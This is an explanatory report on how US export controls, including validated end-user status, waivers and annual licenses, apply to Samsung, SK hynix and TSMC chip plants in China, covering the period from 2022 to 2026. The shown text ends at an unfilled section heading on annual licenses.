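# How US export controls treat allied-owned chip plants in China

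## Foreign-owned chip plants in China and the controls that reach them

South Korea's Samsung Electronics and SK hynix and Taiwan's TSMC make some of their chips in China. A fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers, needs a steady supply of machines, spare parts, software and visiting technicians. Much of that supply comes from the United States or depends on US technology, which brings it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on which goods, software and technology need a license. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers these rules.

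Since October 2022 BIS has used the EAR to limit China's ability to make advanced chips, mainly by targeting fabs owned by Chinese companies. The Korean and Taiwanese plants in China make chips more advanced than the limits BIS set, but they are allied-owned fabs, meaning that their owners and ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States or a country aligned with it. Cutting them off would hurt friendly companies and reduce the world's supply of memory chips, but leaving them alone would let advanced US machines keep entering China. BIS has tried temporary waivers, then open-ended permissions, and, since the start of 2026, one-year licenses.

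### What the plants make

The four main sites produce three kinds of chip. Logic chips, such as phone processors and the accelerators that train AI models, carry out instructions. Makers label generations of logic chips in nanometers (nm). A smaller number means a later and denser process, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

DRAM is working memory. It stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting its contents, and it loses them when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its data without power. Makers stack NAND cells in layers and identify each generation by its number of layers.

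An AI data center needs accelerators, DRAM and NAND. Accelerators do the arithmetic. DRAM supplies them with data, partly as ordinary server memory (the current standard is DDR5) and partly as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked and mounted beside the accelerator. NAND goes into the solid-state drives that hold training data and saved models. The AI boom has raised demand for memory as well as processors. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, found that the combined revenue of the five largest NAND makers rose 83.7 percent from the previous quarter in the first quarter of 2026, to more than $38.9 billion. It attributed the increase to cloud companies buying drives for data centers.

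Samsung's plant in Xi'an, which opened in 2014, makes NAND. China accounted for roughly 30 to 35 percent of Samsung's NAND output in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026). Samsung spent 465.4 billion won on the plant that year, two-thirds more than in 2024, after largely holding back investment between 2020 and 2023. It planned to replace 128-layer NAND with 236-layer. By March 2026 Samsung had completed the first phase of that change and was mass-producing 236-layer chips, and a second facility on the site was due to move to 286 layers by the end of the year, according to Korean press reports gathered in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Advances Xi’an to 236-Layer NAND; SK hynix Eyes Dalian Upgrade* (2026).

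SK hynix has two plants in China. The Wuxi plant, which dates from 2006, makes DRAM. TrendForce put China's share of the company's DRAM production in 2025 at around 35 to 40 percent. Investment in the Wuxi plant doubled that year to 581 billion won and moved it from the 1z generation of DRAM to the next, 1a, which made mass production of DDR5 possible.

The other plant, in Dalian, makes NAND. Intel began building it in 2007 and later used it for flash memory, according to heise online's *Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix*. SK hynix agreed to buy it for $9 billion in 2020 and took it over shortly before the 2022 controls, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The plant is a production hub for Solidigm, SK hynix's California-based subsidiary, which sells solid-state drives for data centers. SK hynix made about 40 to 45 percent of its NAND in China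 in 2025. In March 2026, Dalian was still making 192-layer chips, more than two generations behind the 321-layer chips that the company was ramping up elsewhere, and TrendForce relayed a report that SK hynix was considering a move to a layer count in the mid-200s. China's market regulator attached conditions to the purchase that require sustained output of certain data-center drives, so SK hynix cannot simply let the plant decline.

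TSMC's plant in Nanjing makes logic chips for outside customers. TSMC set up the local company in May 2016 and began volume production in 2018. As of September 2025, the plant ran about 20,000 wafers a month at 16/12nm and 40,000 at the older 28/22nm, according to TrendForce's *US to End TSMC Nanjing Waiver by End-2025* (2025), and served specialty demand such as chips for cars. Both processes are far behind those used for AI accelerators. These four plants are linked to AI data centers mainly through memory chips.

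Nanjing is also a small part of TSMC, usually estimated at 3 percent of the company's capacity. The wafer figures above, divided by the total of more than 17 million a year in TSMC's *Fab Capacity*, give a share closer to 4 percent. Its share of revenue is smaller. TSMC reported NT$70.8 billion for the Nanjing unit in 2025, or 1.9 percent of the group's NT$3,809 billion, down from about 2.4 percent in 2024. The plant is nonetheless very profitable for its size. Its 2025 net profit of NT$27.6 billion was higher than the NT$16.1 billion from TSMC's new plant in Arizona. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2025 Overseas Split* (2026) repeats the explanation that most of the equipment in the Chinese fabs has already been depreciated.

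The Korean plants matter more, both to their owners and to memory buyers. Samsung had 31.6 percent of the NAND market by revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and SK hynix had 17.6 percent. If the 2025 production shares still held, Xi'an and Dalian together supplied roughly a sixth to a fifth of the world's NAND. This is only a rough estimate because it combines revenue with output and uses figures from different years. It is consistent with an older count in SemiAnalysis' *2022 NAND Process Technology Comparison*, which put China's share of world NAND production, including that of the Chinese maker YMTC, at 24 percent in the third quarter of 2022.

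### How US law reaches a Korean or Taiwanese plant

A Korean company may need a US license to move its own machine from its factory in Korea to its factory in China, because the EAR apply to the item regardless of who owns it. A machine made in the United States stays under the regulations for as long as it exists. Sending it from California to Wuxi is an export, sending it on from Korea to Wuxi is a reexport, and moving it between two sites inside China is an in-country transfer. Any of the three can require a license. According to Korean press reports, SK hynix shipped equipment from its Korean plants to China in 2025 and sent aging tools back. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* that the licensing requirements cover controlled items from the plants' parent companies as well as from outside suppliers.

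Machines built outside the United States can fall under the EAR too. A foreign machine is covered if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value. Under the foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made item is also covered if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Each rule adds a condition about the item's destination or use, so a link to US technology does not trigger a license requirement by itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October 2022 rule, created two of these rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers. It also widened a third to cover foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties subject to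 extra license requirements. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the main non-American toolmakers, run separate licensing systems, and their control lists do not match the US one.

These rules alone would leave out much of what a fab uses, because many parts and materials are too ordinary to appear on a control list. The October 2022 rule covered such items by adding a control on end use. An exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it is for developing or producing chips at a fab in China that makes chips beyond certain technical thresholds. For some items, the requirement applies even when the exporter does not know whether the fab can make such chips. BIS can also notify a company directly that a particular shipment needs a license. No license exception overrides this control, including the one that normally lets suppliers send replacement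 parts for equipment they have lawfully exported, so a supplier needs a license to send such a fab even a spare valve.

The last route applies even when no US-controlled item is involved. US persons, including citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone physically in the United States, need a license to support the development or production of the covered chips in China. The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the government to control what US persons do in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles and chemical or biological weapons. Earlier rules on that basis generally applied only when people knew they were contributing to a prohibited use. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that this condition no longer worked for China, where the policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately merges civilian and military research and industry,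 so that a supplier often cannot tell where a chip will end up. The 2022 rule therefore requires a license even when the person cannot determine the precise end use. It covers services as well as foreign-made items that the EAR do not otherwise reach. Under the 2022 text, an American engineer employed by a Japanese toolmaker could need a license to work on a Japanese machine in a fab in China that makes the covered chips.

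Together, these provisions make it very hard to run an advanced fab in China without US permission. The owner would need machines with no significant US content or basis in US technology, and non-US persons to install and repair them. For some steps, such machines may not exist. In September 2025, TrendForce relayed an assessment that Chinese toolmakers had advanced in cleaning, deposition and etching, but that none was known to offer lithography machines (which print the circuit pattern) suitable for 16nm.

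### The October 2022 thresholds

The thresholds decide which fabs the end-use control and the US-person rule apply to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the press release that accompanied the rule, gives one for each kind of chip:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors (transistors that stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it) at 16nm or 14nm, or below;
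- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18nm or less, the half-pitch being half the distance between repeated lines in the memory array;
- NAND with 128 layers or more.

BIS gave the same military reasons for controlling memory chips as for controlling logic chips. Denser chips work faster, store more and use less energy per calculation, and the agency linked those gains to modeling nuclear explosions and simulating missiles.

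All four plants are over the line.

| Plant | Threshold that applies | Process at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND, 128 layers or more | 128 layers before the upgrade; 236 by March 2026 |
| SK hynix, Dalian | NAND, 128 layers or more | 192 layers in March 2026 |
| SK hynix, Wuxi | DRAM, half-pitch of 18nm or less | 1z, then 1a after the latest investment; both below 18nm |
| TSMC, Nanjing | Non-planar logic, 16/14nm or below | 16/12nm, alongside 28/22nm, in September 2025 |

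Xi'an's older 128-layer product sat exactly at the limit, since the rule covers 128 layers "or more". Nanjing exceeds the logic threshold because of a minority of its output. Two-thirds of its wafers are at 28/22nm, which the threshold does not cover, but the license requirement applies to the whole facility. A tool for a 28nm line therefore needs a license if the facility also makes 16nm chips. TSMC's other Chinese plant, in Shanghai, makes chips at 130nm, a process from around the turn of the century. Taiwan's economics ministry said in 2025 that Nanjing was the only TSMC site in China under BIS controls.

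The thresholds are also fixed, while memory technology keeps advancing. A NAND plant that had stopped at 127 layers in 2022 to stay clear of the rule would by now be making chips that fewer and fewer customers want. Korean press reports cite weak demand for older generations as one reason for Samsung's upgrade. An allied-owned memory plant that stays competitive therefore moves further past the threshold every few years. The 2022 thresholds determine whether such a plant needs permission, but not how far beyond them BIS should let it go.

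### Why the rule treated allied owners differently

Applications to supply most fabs over the line faced a presumption of denial, which means that BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant. BIS made an exception for plants in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or in a country in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, two EAR lists of friendly governments. South Korea is in A:5 and Taiwan is in A:6. For those plants, BIS would decide case by case, based on factors including the level of technology, the customers and the plant's compliance plans.

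This is the first form of the headquarters test, under which a site's treatment depends on where its owner is based as well as where the site is. The wording was loose, because the rule referred to where the "end users" were headquartered and did not mention their parent companies. Samsung's Xi'an plant belongs to a subsidiary registered in China, so the test helps Samsung only if officials go by the parent's headquarters rather than the subsidiary's. The press release described the same division in terms of ownership, between facilities "owned by PRC entities" and those owned by multinationals. The two versions give the same result for Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC, but they could differ for a multinational based in a country on neither list, which would be treated favorably under the press release's description but not under the rule.

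The case for treating allied-owned plants differently from Chinese-owned ones rests on the danger BIS named in the rule's preamble, "the ability to produce indigenously within China" chips with military uses. A fab that Samsung owns and runs does not directly give a Chinese company that ability. Samsung decides what the plant makes and who buys it, and it has commercial reasons to keep its process recipes from Chinese rivals. Refusing to supply the plant with parts would mostly punish a company from an allied country. BIS was also worried about supply chains, and in the same rule it issued a temporary general license for limited manufacturing work in China on items for use outside China.

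But ownership is an imperfect stand-in for control. Whoever owns the plant, the machines are in China, much of the workforce is local, and Chinese firms can buy the output. BIS seems to acknowledge this in the factors it chose for case-by-case review. A company headquartered in a friendly country has its application considered on its merits, but it must still satisfy officials about technology, customers and safeguards.

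The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026 that would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, makes a similar distinction. In April TrendForce, citing a Korean report, said the bill's definition of critical facilities excludes existing plants owned and operated by companies headquartered outside "countries of concern", which could include the plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian.

Case-by-case review works poorly, however, for a factory that runs around the clock and buys from many suppliers. BIS later estimated that the three Korean-owned plants alone would generate more than 1,000 license applications a year. From the first weeks, the agency looked for ways to spare these plants the ordinary process. The main one was validated end-user (VEU) status, which lets a named company receive listed items at listed sites without a separate license for each shipment.

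### Timeline

- **October 7, 2022:** The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect, followed by the US-person rule on October 12 and the advanced computing and supercomputer controls on October 21.
- **October 2022:** BIS waived the new restrictions for the allied-owned plants, in TSMC's case through temporary approvals.
- **2023:** BIS expanded VEU status for Samsung and SK hynix to all items subject to the EAR except certain extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment; Dalian, still listed under Intel's name, had a narrower authorization.
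- **2024:** TSMC's Nanjing plant received VEU status, which TSMC described in its annual report as "a permanent authorization" while warning that the US might end it.
- **August 29, 2025:** BIS announced that it would revoke the status of the three Korean-owned plants, and TSMC disclosed within days that Nanjing would lose its status too.
- **December 31, 2025:** VEU status ended for all four plants.
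- **January 2026:** Annual licenses with quantity limits took over, and Aaj TV's *US grants TSMC annual licence to import US chipmaking tools into China* carried TSMC's statement that suppliers to Nanjing would not need individual licenses.
- **December 4, 2026:** Solidigm was reported to have dropped a plan for a NAND plant in New York, after delays in US approval for equipment to expand Dalian, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

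## Granting waivers and validated end-user status

### The one-year authorizations of October 2022

The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect on a Friday. By the following Tuesday, the US Commerce Department had told Samsung and SK hynix that it would not yet apply the controls to their Chinese plants, according to industry sources cited in *US to allow Samsung, SK Hynix to import to China for 1 year* (Jeong and Hwang, 2022). BIS set out the terms in letters to the companies, so the companies' own statements are the main evidence of what the letters allowed.

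SK hynix gave the fullest account, in a statement quoted in *US suspends export control of Samsung, SK in China for 1 year* (Baek, 2022). The letter authorized the company and its "current suppliers and business partners" to do what was necessary to maintain current production in China for one year without further licenses. SK hynix also said that it could bring in equipment for developing and producing DRAM. Maintaining current production might require little more than spare parts and replacements, but developing DRAM implies new processes and new machines.

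TSMC's authorization covered expansion as well as maintenance. Chief executive C. C. Wei told analysts on October 13 that the company had just received one-year permission for its 28nm expansion at Nanjing, which was on schedule, according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022). The 28nm line needed permission only because it shares a facility with 16nm production. In its annual report for 2022, TSMC described the permission more narrowly, as a general authorization to maintain the fab's operations. Samsung declined to comment to Baek, but Caixin's *Global Chipmakers Win Waiver to Use Lower-Tech U.S. Products in Chinese Factories* (2022) lists it with TSMC and Intel among the companies that said they had one-year waivers.

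The waivers solved the immediate problem by letting suppliers keep shipping without applying for each machine, but they lasted only a year. Toolmakers were running behind on deliveries in 2022. When TSMC cut its capital budget for that year to about $36 billion, it attributed half of the reduction to delivery problems. That budget covers the whole company, and most of it goes to advanced plants outside China, but similar delays at a plant on a one-year waiver would mean that a machine ordered in the spring might arrive after the waiver had lapsed. An upgrade like Xi'an's move from 128-layer to 236-layer NAND takes years and needs machines from many suppliers, and the first machines to arrive bring in little revenue until the rest are in place.

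Owners could not be sure that their waivers would be renewed. TSMC warned its shareholders that it might not secure further authorizations in time, or at all. Samsung held back investment at Xi'an from 2020 until 2023, but the controls began only in 2022, so the short waivers can explain at most the last part of that lull.

BIS let the one-year waivers for Samsung and SK hynix run their term, then replaced them on October 9, 2023, with indefinite permission to keep supplying the companies' plants in China (Lim 2023, *How TSMC and other firms making the most advanced semiconductors are getting a reprieve*). Choi Sang-mok, a senior South Korean presidential secretary, said the industry's most significant trade issues were resolved. TSMC received another temporary extension that week.

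Lim also quotes Lucy Chen of Isaiah Research, a Taiwanese firm, who argued for the change. Chen said that if the foreign plants lost their supplies, their customers would turn to Chinese memory makers and foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs), and the United States would have less control over the industry and less visibility into it. The argument is strongest for products that Chinese companies can already make, such as 28nm logic, and weaker where the foreign plant is well ahead of its Chinese rivals, because customers would have no local supplier to turn to.

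### A program that began with Chinese chipmakers

The new permission took the form of VEU status, which BIS had created in June 2007, fifteen years before the 2022 controls. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls for the People's Republic of China* (2007) introduced the status to make trade easier with civilian customers in China. The same rule tightened controls on about 20 kinds of product when an exporter knew that they were meant for a military end use there.

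In comments on the 2006 draft, some exporters complained that they would help a customer through a laborious application, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would then publish the customer's name where competitors could see it. Others doubted that companies in China would submit to US jurisdiction. BIS replied that the program was voluntary and that many Chinese buyers already had several American suppliers, all of which would benefit.

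The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first list of validated end-users that October, in *Approved End-Users and Respective Eligible Items for the People's Republic of China* (2007). It named five companies with 14 sites. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had five of the sites, and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC, another Chinese chipmaker, had two. The others were Applied Materials' Chinese unit, National Semiconductor and a maker of composite aircraft parts in Tianjin. The five companies had received about $54 million of the listed goods under license in 2006, or 18 percent of all licensed US exports to China. BIS described the program as serving companies with a record of using controlled items responsibly.

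SMIC could receive most categories of controlled chipmaking equipment without a license. Semiconductor Digest (2007) listed machines for ion implantation, etching, wafer handling and lithography among the goods open to the new VEUs. Fifteen years later, BIS was refusing much of this equipment to advanced Chinese-owned fabs.

By June 2008, only one of the three VEUs cleared for chipmaking equipment had received any under the program, according to *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. GAO urged Commerce to suspend the program until the United States and China agreed on inspections, but Commerce refused. China asked Commerce to approve no more VEUs until the two sides had settled the terms, according to FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*.

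The allied-owned memory plants joined later. SK hynix's Wuxi plant was first approved in October 2010, based on the first Federal Register citation in its entry, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to date each VEU's first approval. Samsung's Xi'an plant followed in July 2013, a year before it opened. The same rule also added AMEC, a Chinese maker of chipmaking tools (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2013). That September, *Addition and Revision to the List of Validated End-Users in the People's Republic of China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2013) added Intel's Dalian plant, which SK hynix now owns. The committee's rules thus gave Chinese-owned and foreign-owned plants the same status.

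SMIC stayed on the validated end-user list for nine years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed one of its sites, Cension in Chengdu, citing a material change at SMIC, and said neither company had done anything prohibited. In May 2014, BIS added another SMIC site and another eligible item in *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2014). It removed the company altogether in December 2016. According to BIS's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), SMIC had asked to leave, and the removal was "not in response to activities of concern". The notice gives no reason for the request.

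Four years later BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. It cited China's military-civil fusion policy and evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern in the Chinese military industrial complex", according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Publishes Additions to Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020). These grounds show a weakness in approving a company indefinitely, since the approval rests on a record that the company may not keep up. They do not establish that SMIC misused anything it had received as a VEU, or that the committee was wrong about the company in 2007. Removing a company from the VEU list also stops only future deliveries, since the VEU procedure does not require it to return the machines it already has.

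### How a company gets onto the list, and off it

Section 748.15 of the EAR and three supplements govern the validated end-user program. The company that will use the goods can apply, or a supplier can apply on its behalf. The US government can also nominate a company, which may decline.

An application to the Bureau of Industry and Security must describe the company's ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments or armed forces. The applicant lists each item it wants by its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code for a type of product on the US control list, with technical details and the intended use. It gives the address where the items will be used, names any place it plans to send them afterward and explains how it will keep records. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a commitment to follow the VEU rules and admit US officials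 for on-site reviews.

The application goes to the End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs and on which State, Defense and Energy also sit, with other agencies as needed. Under section 748.15, the Bureau of Industry and Security directs the committee to consider a range of information, including:

- whether the company has used goods exclusively for appropriate purposes;
- whether it has complied with US export controls and is able to meet the VEU conditions;
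- whether officials should visit before approval, and whether the company agrees to reviews afterward;
- its relationships with US and foreign companies;
- the export controls of the government where the site stands, and that government's support for multilateral control regimes.

None of these factors directly tests where a company is headquartered. A Korean parent may well help, since the application shows who owns the company and the committee considers its foreign relationships. But even for a Samsung plant, the committee considers China's export controls rather than South Korea's.

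The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous committee vote to approve a company or to add items to an existing approval, but only a majority vote to remove either. A plant that loses its VEU status therefore needs every agency's agreement to regain it. The Defense Department can also hold up a new kind of machine for a plant that already has VEU status, even if the other departments approve. An agency that disagrees with the result can take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which hears disputes over license applications, so a single objection may not be final.

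The committee has 30 days to decide after every member agency receives the complete application. Days spent waiting for more information from the applicant don't count. Once the government makes a final decision, BIS can publish the change to the list without further clearance from the agencies.

Each entry on the list in supplement 7 names the company, the addresses where it may receive goods and the items it may receive there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End-User Program FAQs* explains that a company may not pass goods to another of its own sites unless that site also has approval. A machine that SK hynix imported for Wuxi could go to Dalian under VEU status only if Dalian's entry also covered that type of machine. Goods that the United States controls for missile technology or crime control reasons are never eligible.

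Once the goods arrive in China, the company may use them only for civil purposes, and not for any activity covered by part 744 of the EAR, which contains the US end-use controls. It must also use them at its own facility or at one over which it "demonstrates effective control". This condition allows for joint ventures, in which a company may run a plant without owning all of it, and keeps machines from passing to contractors or affiliates. The company needs authorization from BIS to sell a machine or send it elsewhere.

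BIS can revise, suspend or revoke VEU status at any time, and the Cension case shows that it does not need to find misconduct. Companies and newspapers misleadingly called the status permanent because it has no expiry date. A company must promptly report any material change in its circumstances, and the committee may revoke or amend the approval in response.

### What the October 2023 rule changed

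Samsung and SK hynix had both held VEU status for years when the 2022 controls arrived, but they still needed waivers because companies could not use goods obtained under VEU status for activities restricted by part 744. Samsung's original entry, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2013) published, already included ECCN 3B001.c, the category for certain etching machines. In October 2022, BIS added the production of advanced chips in China to part 744. The restricted activities now included making 128-layer NAND in Xi'an, so although Samsung's entry still listed etching machines, it no longer allowed suppliers to send them for the plant's main product.

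The Bureau of Industry and Security fixed this in *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023), a rule that took effect on October 17, 2023. It issued the rule without prior notice or public comment, as US export control law allows. For Samsung's Xi'an plant and SK hynix's Wuxi plant, the rule lifted the end-use control on advanced fabs and the matching parts of the US-person rule. The rest of part 744 still applied, including its restrictions on military uses.

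The rule also replaced the lists of individual ECCNs with a much broader grant. Samsung could now receive all items subject to the EAR that were necessary to develop or produce NAND, and SK hynix could receive the same for DRAM. The grant excluded extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment, which prints the finest circuit patterns using very short-wavelength light, and the parts, software and technology specially designed for it. The general bar on missile technology and crime control items remained.

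The EUV exception is worded differently for Samsung and SK hynix. In Samsung's entry, the word "therefor" ties the excluded parts, software and technology to EUV equipment. BIS left that word out of SK hynix's entry. Read literally, SK hynix's entry would exclude every specially designed part for making DRAM, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. The sensible reading is that both entries exclude only EUV equipment and its parts, software and technology.

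This exception restricts Wuxi more than Xi'an. DRAM makers have started to use EUV for their finest patterns as they shrink the memory cell, while NAND makers advance mainly by adding layers, which depends more on deposition and etching. The rule left Samsung almost completely free to modernize Xi'an. It did not limit the number of layers or the number of machines Samsung could bring in, so it allowed the upgrade to 236 layers that Samsung funded in 2025.

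BIS could have used the same procedure to write a narrower grant. The VEU list can specify items one by one, as it did for Samsung in 2013, so BIS could have added the machines needed to keep existing lines running and left out those needed for later generations. That would have been laborious, because a fab uses thousands of kinds of parts and many machines can serve several generations. BIS avoided this work by using broad wording, but it also gave up the chance to hold the plants at their 2023 level.

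The change did not cover the Dalian plant, which SK hynix was already running but which was still on the list under Intel's name. The sale was not complete until early 2025, according to an Intel filing cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix Factories*.

### One etching machine on its way to Xi'an

Suppose a toolmaker in California sells Samsung an etching machine in 2024. In a NAND plant, such machines use plasma to bore deep, narrow holes through the chip's stack of layers, and the memory cells form along the walls. Adding layers makes the holes deeper, so an upgrade usually requires new machines.

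If Xi'an had no VEU status, the toolmaker would have to apply to BIS for a license, naming the machine, the plant and the intended use. For most licensed goods worth more than $50,000, the 2007 rule also required a statement about the end user from China's Ministry of Commerce, and a modern etcher costs far more than that. An interagency panel would then examine the machine and the customer, and would decide case by case because Samsung is Korean. GAO explains that approvals often come with conditions on how the customer may use the machine. US officials may also check on the machine after delivery.

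Each license would cover only the specified goods from one supplier. A Japanese company sending a deposition machine with enough US content to fall under the EAR would need its own license. A supplier sending a replacement valve two years later would need one too, unless an earlier license covered the valve. American engineers might also need permission for their work.

VEU status under the 2023 rule removes most of these steps, including the license application and the wait for the Chinese ministry. The toolmaker checks that Samsung's entry covers the machine and the Xi'an address. Before its first VEU shipment, it gets a certification from Samsung about the end use and the VEU conditions, and the two companies agree in writing on when the toolmaker will give notice of deliveries. It then ships the machine. The notice lists the contents and their ECCNs and identifies the shipment as made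 under VEU status.

Later deliveries are even simpler because the certification is already in place, and one notice can cover several shipments if the companies have agreed to that. If the machine comes from a warehouse in Korea, the sender is a reexporter and includes the shipment in an annual report to BIS. After installation, the machine must stay in Xi'an. If Samsung later wants to replace it and sell the old machine to a Chinese chipmaker, Samsung must ask BIS for permission.

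For the plant, the main gain is predictability. Samsung can schedule an upgrade around delivery dates without worrying that one late license out of twenty will hold up the other nineteen machines. BIS also has far fewer applications to process, but its officials no longer review each machine before it ships. With individual licenses, they could approve a replacement etcher and refuse one meant for a 286-layer line. Both machines were eligible under the 2023 grant, so the government could only check how Samsung used them or change the grant itself.

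### How Nanjing came under the program

TSMC's process was slower. On October 13, 2023, Taiwan's economics minister, Wang Mei-hua, announced that the United States had extended the company's waiver, without saying for how long. Lim quotes TSMC as saying it could "continue operating in Nanjing" and expected permanent authorization soon. BIS had advised the company to apply for VEU status, according to China Daily's *TSMC seeks permanent approval to ship US chip equipment*, which cites comments TSMC made to Nikkei Asia.

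The Korean companies had received their new terms that same week. They were already on the list, so the committee only had to enlarge two existing entries. TSMC was applying for Nanjing as a new validated end user, and its confirmation came on May 23, 2024, seven months after the extension. That is much longer than the committee's 30-day limit, but the count starts only when the application is complete and stops while the committee waits for answers.

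The exact date of the grant is uncertain. TSMC said in its May 23 statement that it had recently received the authorization. Lin's *TSMC obtains permanent VEU license for Nanjing fab from US* cites Taiwanese media and dates the grant to March 23. That was a Saturday, and the date may be a mistake for May 23.

The terms of TSMC's validated end-user (VEU) status are clearer than the date it was granted. According to TrendForce's *Export Crisis Averted, TSMC's Nanjing Plant Reportedly Granted Indefinite Exemption* (2024), TSMC said that VEU status replaced the temporary written authorizations it had used since October 2022 and gave it no new privileges. Suppliers could keep sending controlled items and services to Nanjing without individual licenses. The temporary authorizations had already allowed the 28nm expansion, so TSMC mainly gained an authorization with no expiry date.

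TSMC's Nanjing plant soon lost its validated end-user status (The Japan Times, 2025). *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* (Jin and Lee, 2025) describes the annual license that followed. This license returned the plant to the one-year terms it had started with in 2022.

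## Withdrawing open-ended status and licensing year by year

### The revocation of 2025

BIS announced on August 29, 2025, that it would remove the Korean-owned plants from the VEU list, and it published the rule in the Federal Register on September 2. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three companies: Samsung China Semiconductor, which runs the Xi'an plant; SK hynix Semiconductor (China), which runs the Wuxi plant; and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), the name under which SK hynix's other plant was still listed. The removal took effect on December 31, 120 days after publication, so the plants and their suppliers had four months to obtain licenses.

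BIS issued the 2025 rule without first asking for public comments, relying on the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts such rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments. BIS had used the same exemption in 2023, when it gave the Korean plants their broad status, so toolmakers and memory buyers had no formal chance to object to either decision. BIS also classed the 2025 rule as "not significant", so it did not need the White House review that larger rules go through.

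TSMC's Nanjing plant does not appear in the rule. US officials told the company separately that its status would end on the same day. Hawkins and Lee (2025), in *U.S. pulls TSMC’s waiver for China shipments of chip supplies*, explain that BIS had no public entry to delete because the government had never published TSMC's status in the Federal Register. The practical effect was the same, but outsiders learned of both the grant and its end mainly from TSMC.

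In the rule, BIS explained the change only by saying that the End-User Review Committee, which can remove a company by majority vote, had decided to remove these three. BIS gave its reasons in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). It called the 2023 expansion of the program a "Biden-era loophole" that let a handful of foreign companies send most US-origin goods, software and technology to China without licenses. BIS said that no US-owned fab had this privilege and that foreign-owned fabs would now lose it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, said the administration wanted to close loopholes, "particularly those that put U.S. companies at a competitive disadvantage".

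"Loophole" is an odd word for the 2023 grant, because BIS wrote it on purpose and published it. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS said in 2023 that the grant came out of close cooperation with Seoul and was meant to prevent supply-chain disruption. A new administration changed the policy in 2025.

BIS was right that no US-owned fab had an authorization as generous as the one Samsung and SK hynix received in 2023, but the VEU program had always been open to US-owned fabs. Intel's Dalian plant joined the list in 2013, when Intel still owned it, with a narrower authorization.

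BIS also said that, after December 31, it intended to approve license applications that let the plants operate their existing fabs, but not those that would expand capacity or upgrade technology.

### What 495 hours leaves out

The rule does put one number on the cost of the change. BIS expected 1,000 additional license applications a year and allowed 29.7 minutes for each:

1,000 × 29.7 minutes = 29,700 minutes = 495 hours

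That is about twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, divided among all the companies that supply three very large factories. BIS made the estimate under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to count the time people spend giving information to the government. It may be roughly right as a count of time spent filling in forms. But the 29.7 minutes is BIS's standing figure for its general application form, and an application for a complicated etching machine may well take longer.

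The estimate's larger omission is everything that happens after an application is submitted. An application that waits 30 days spends 720 hours in the queue, more than BIS's total for all thousand forms. Long waits were a real possibility in August 2025. The Standard, carrying a Reuters report, described thousands of stalled applications for exports to China, some of them for chipmaking equipment worth billions of dollars. The thousand new applications would have joined that queue at about four per working day. There would have been others too, because the estimate excludes TSMC's plant, as ArentFox Schiff points out.

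The estimate also leaves out refusals and lost production. Even at $500 an hour, 495 hours of paperwork would cost about $250,000. TSMC's Nanjing unit had revenue of NT$70.8 billion in 2025, or NT$194 million (roughly $6 million) a day. One missing part would rarely stop a whole plant, since a fab usually has several machines for each step. But if even one application in a hundred ran into serious trouble, the three Korean-owned plants would face ten such problems a year, and a few days of reduced output would cost more than all the paperwork.

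BIS did not have to estimate any of this. The law required it to estimate the paperwork burden, and the exemption from public comment meant it did not have to analyze the effects on small businesses either. Its paperwork estimate of 495 hours is therefore not an official finding that the withdrawal cost little.

### Annual licenses for 2026

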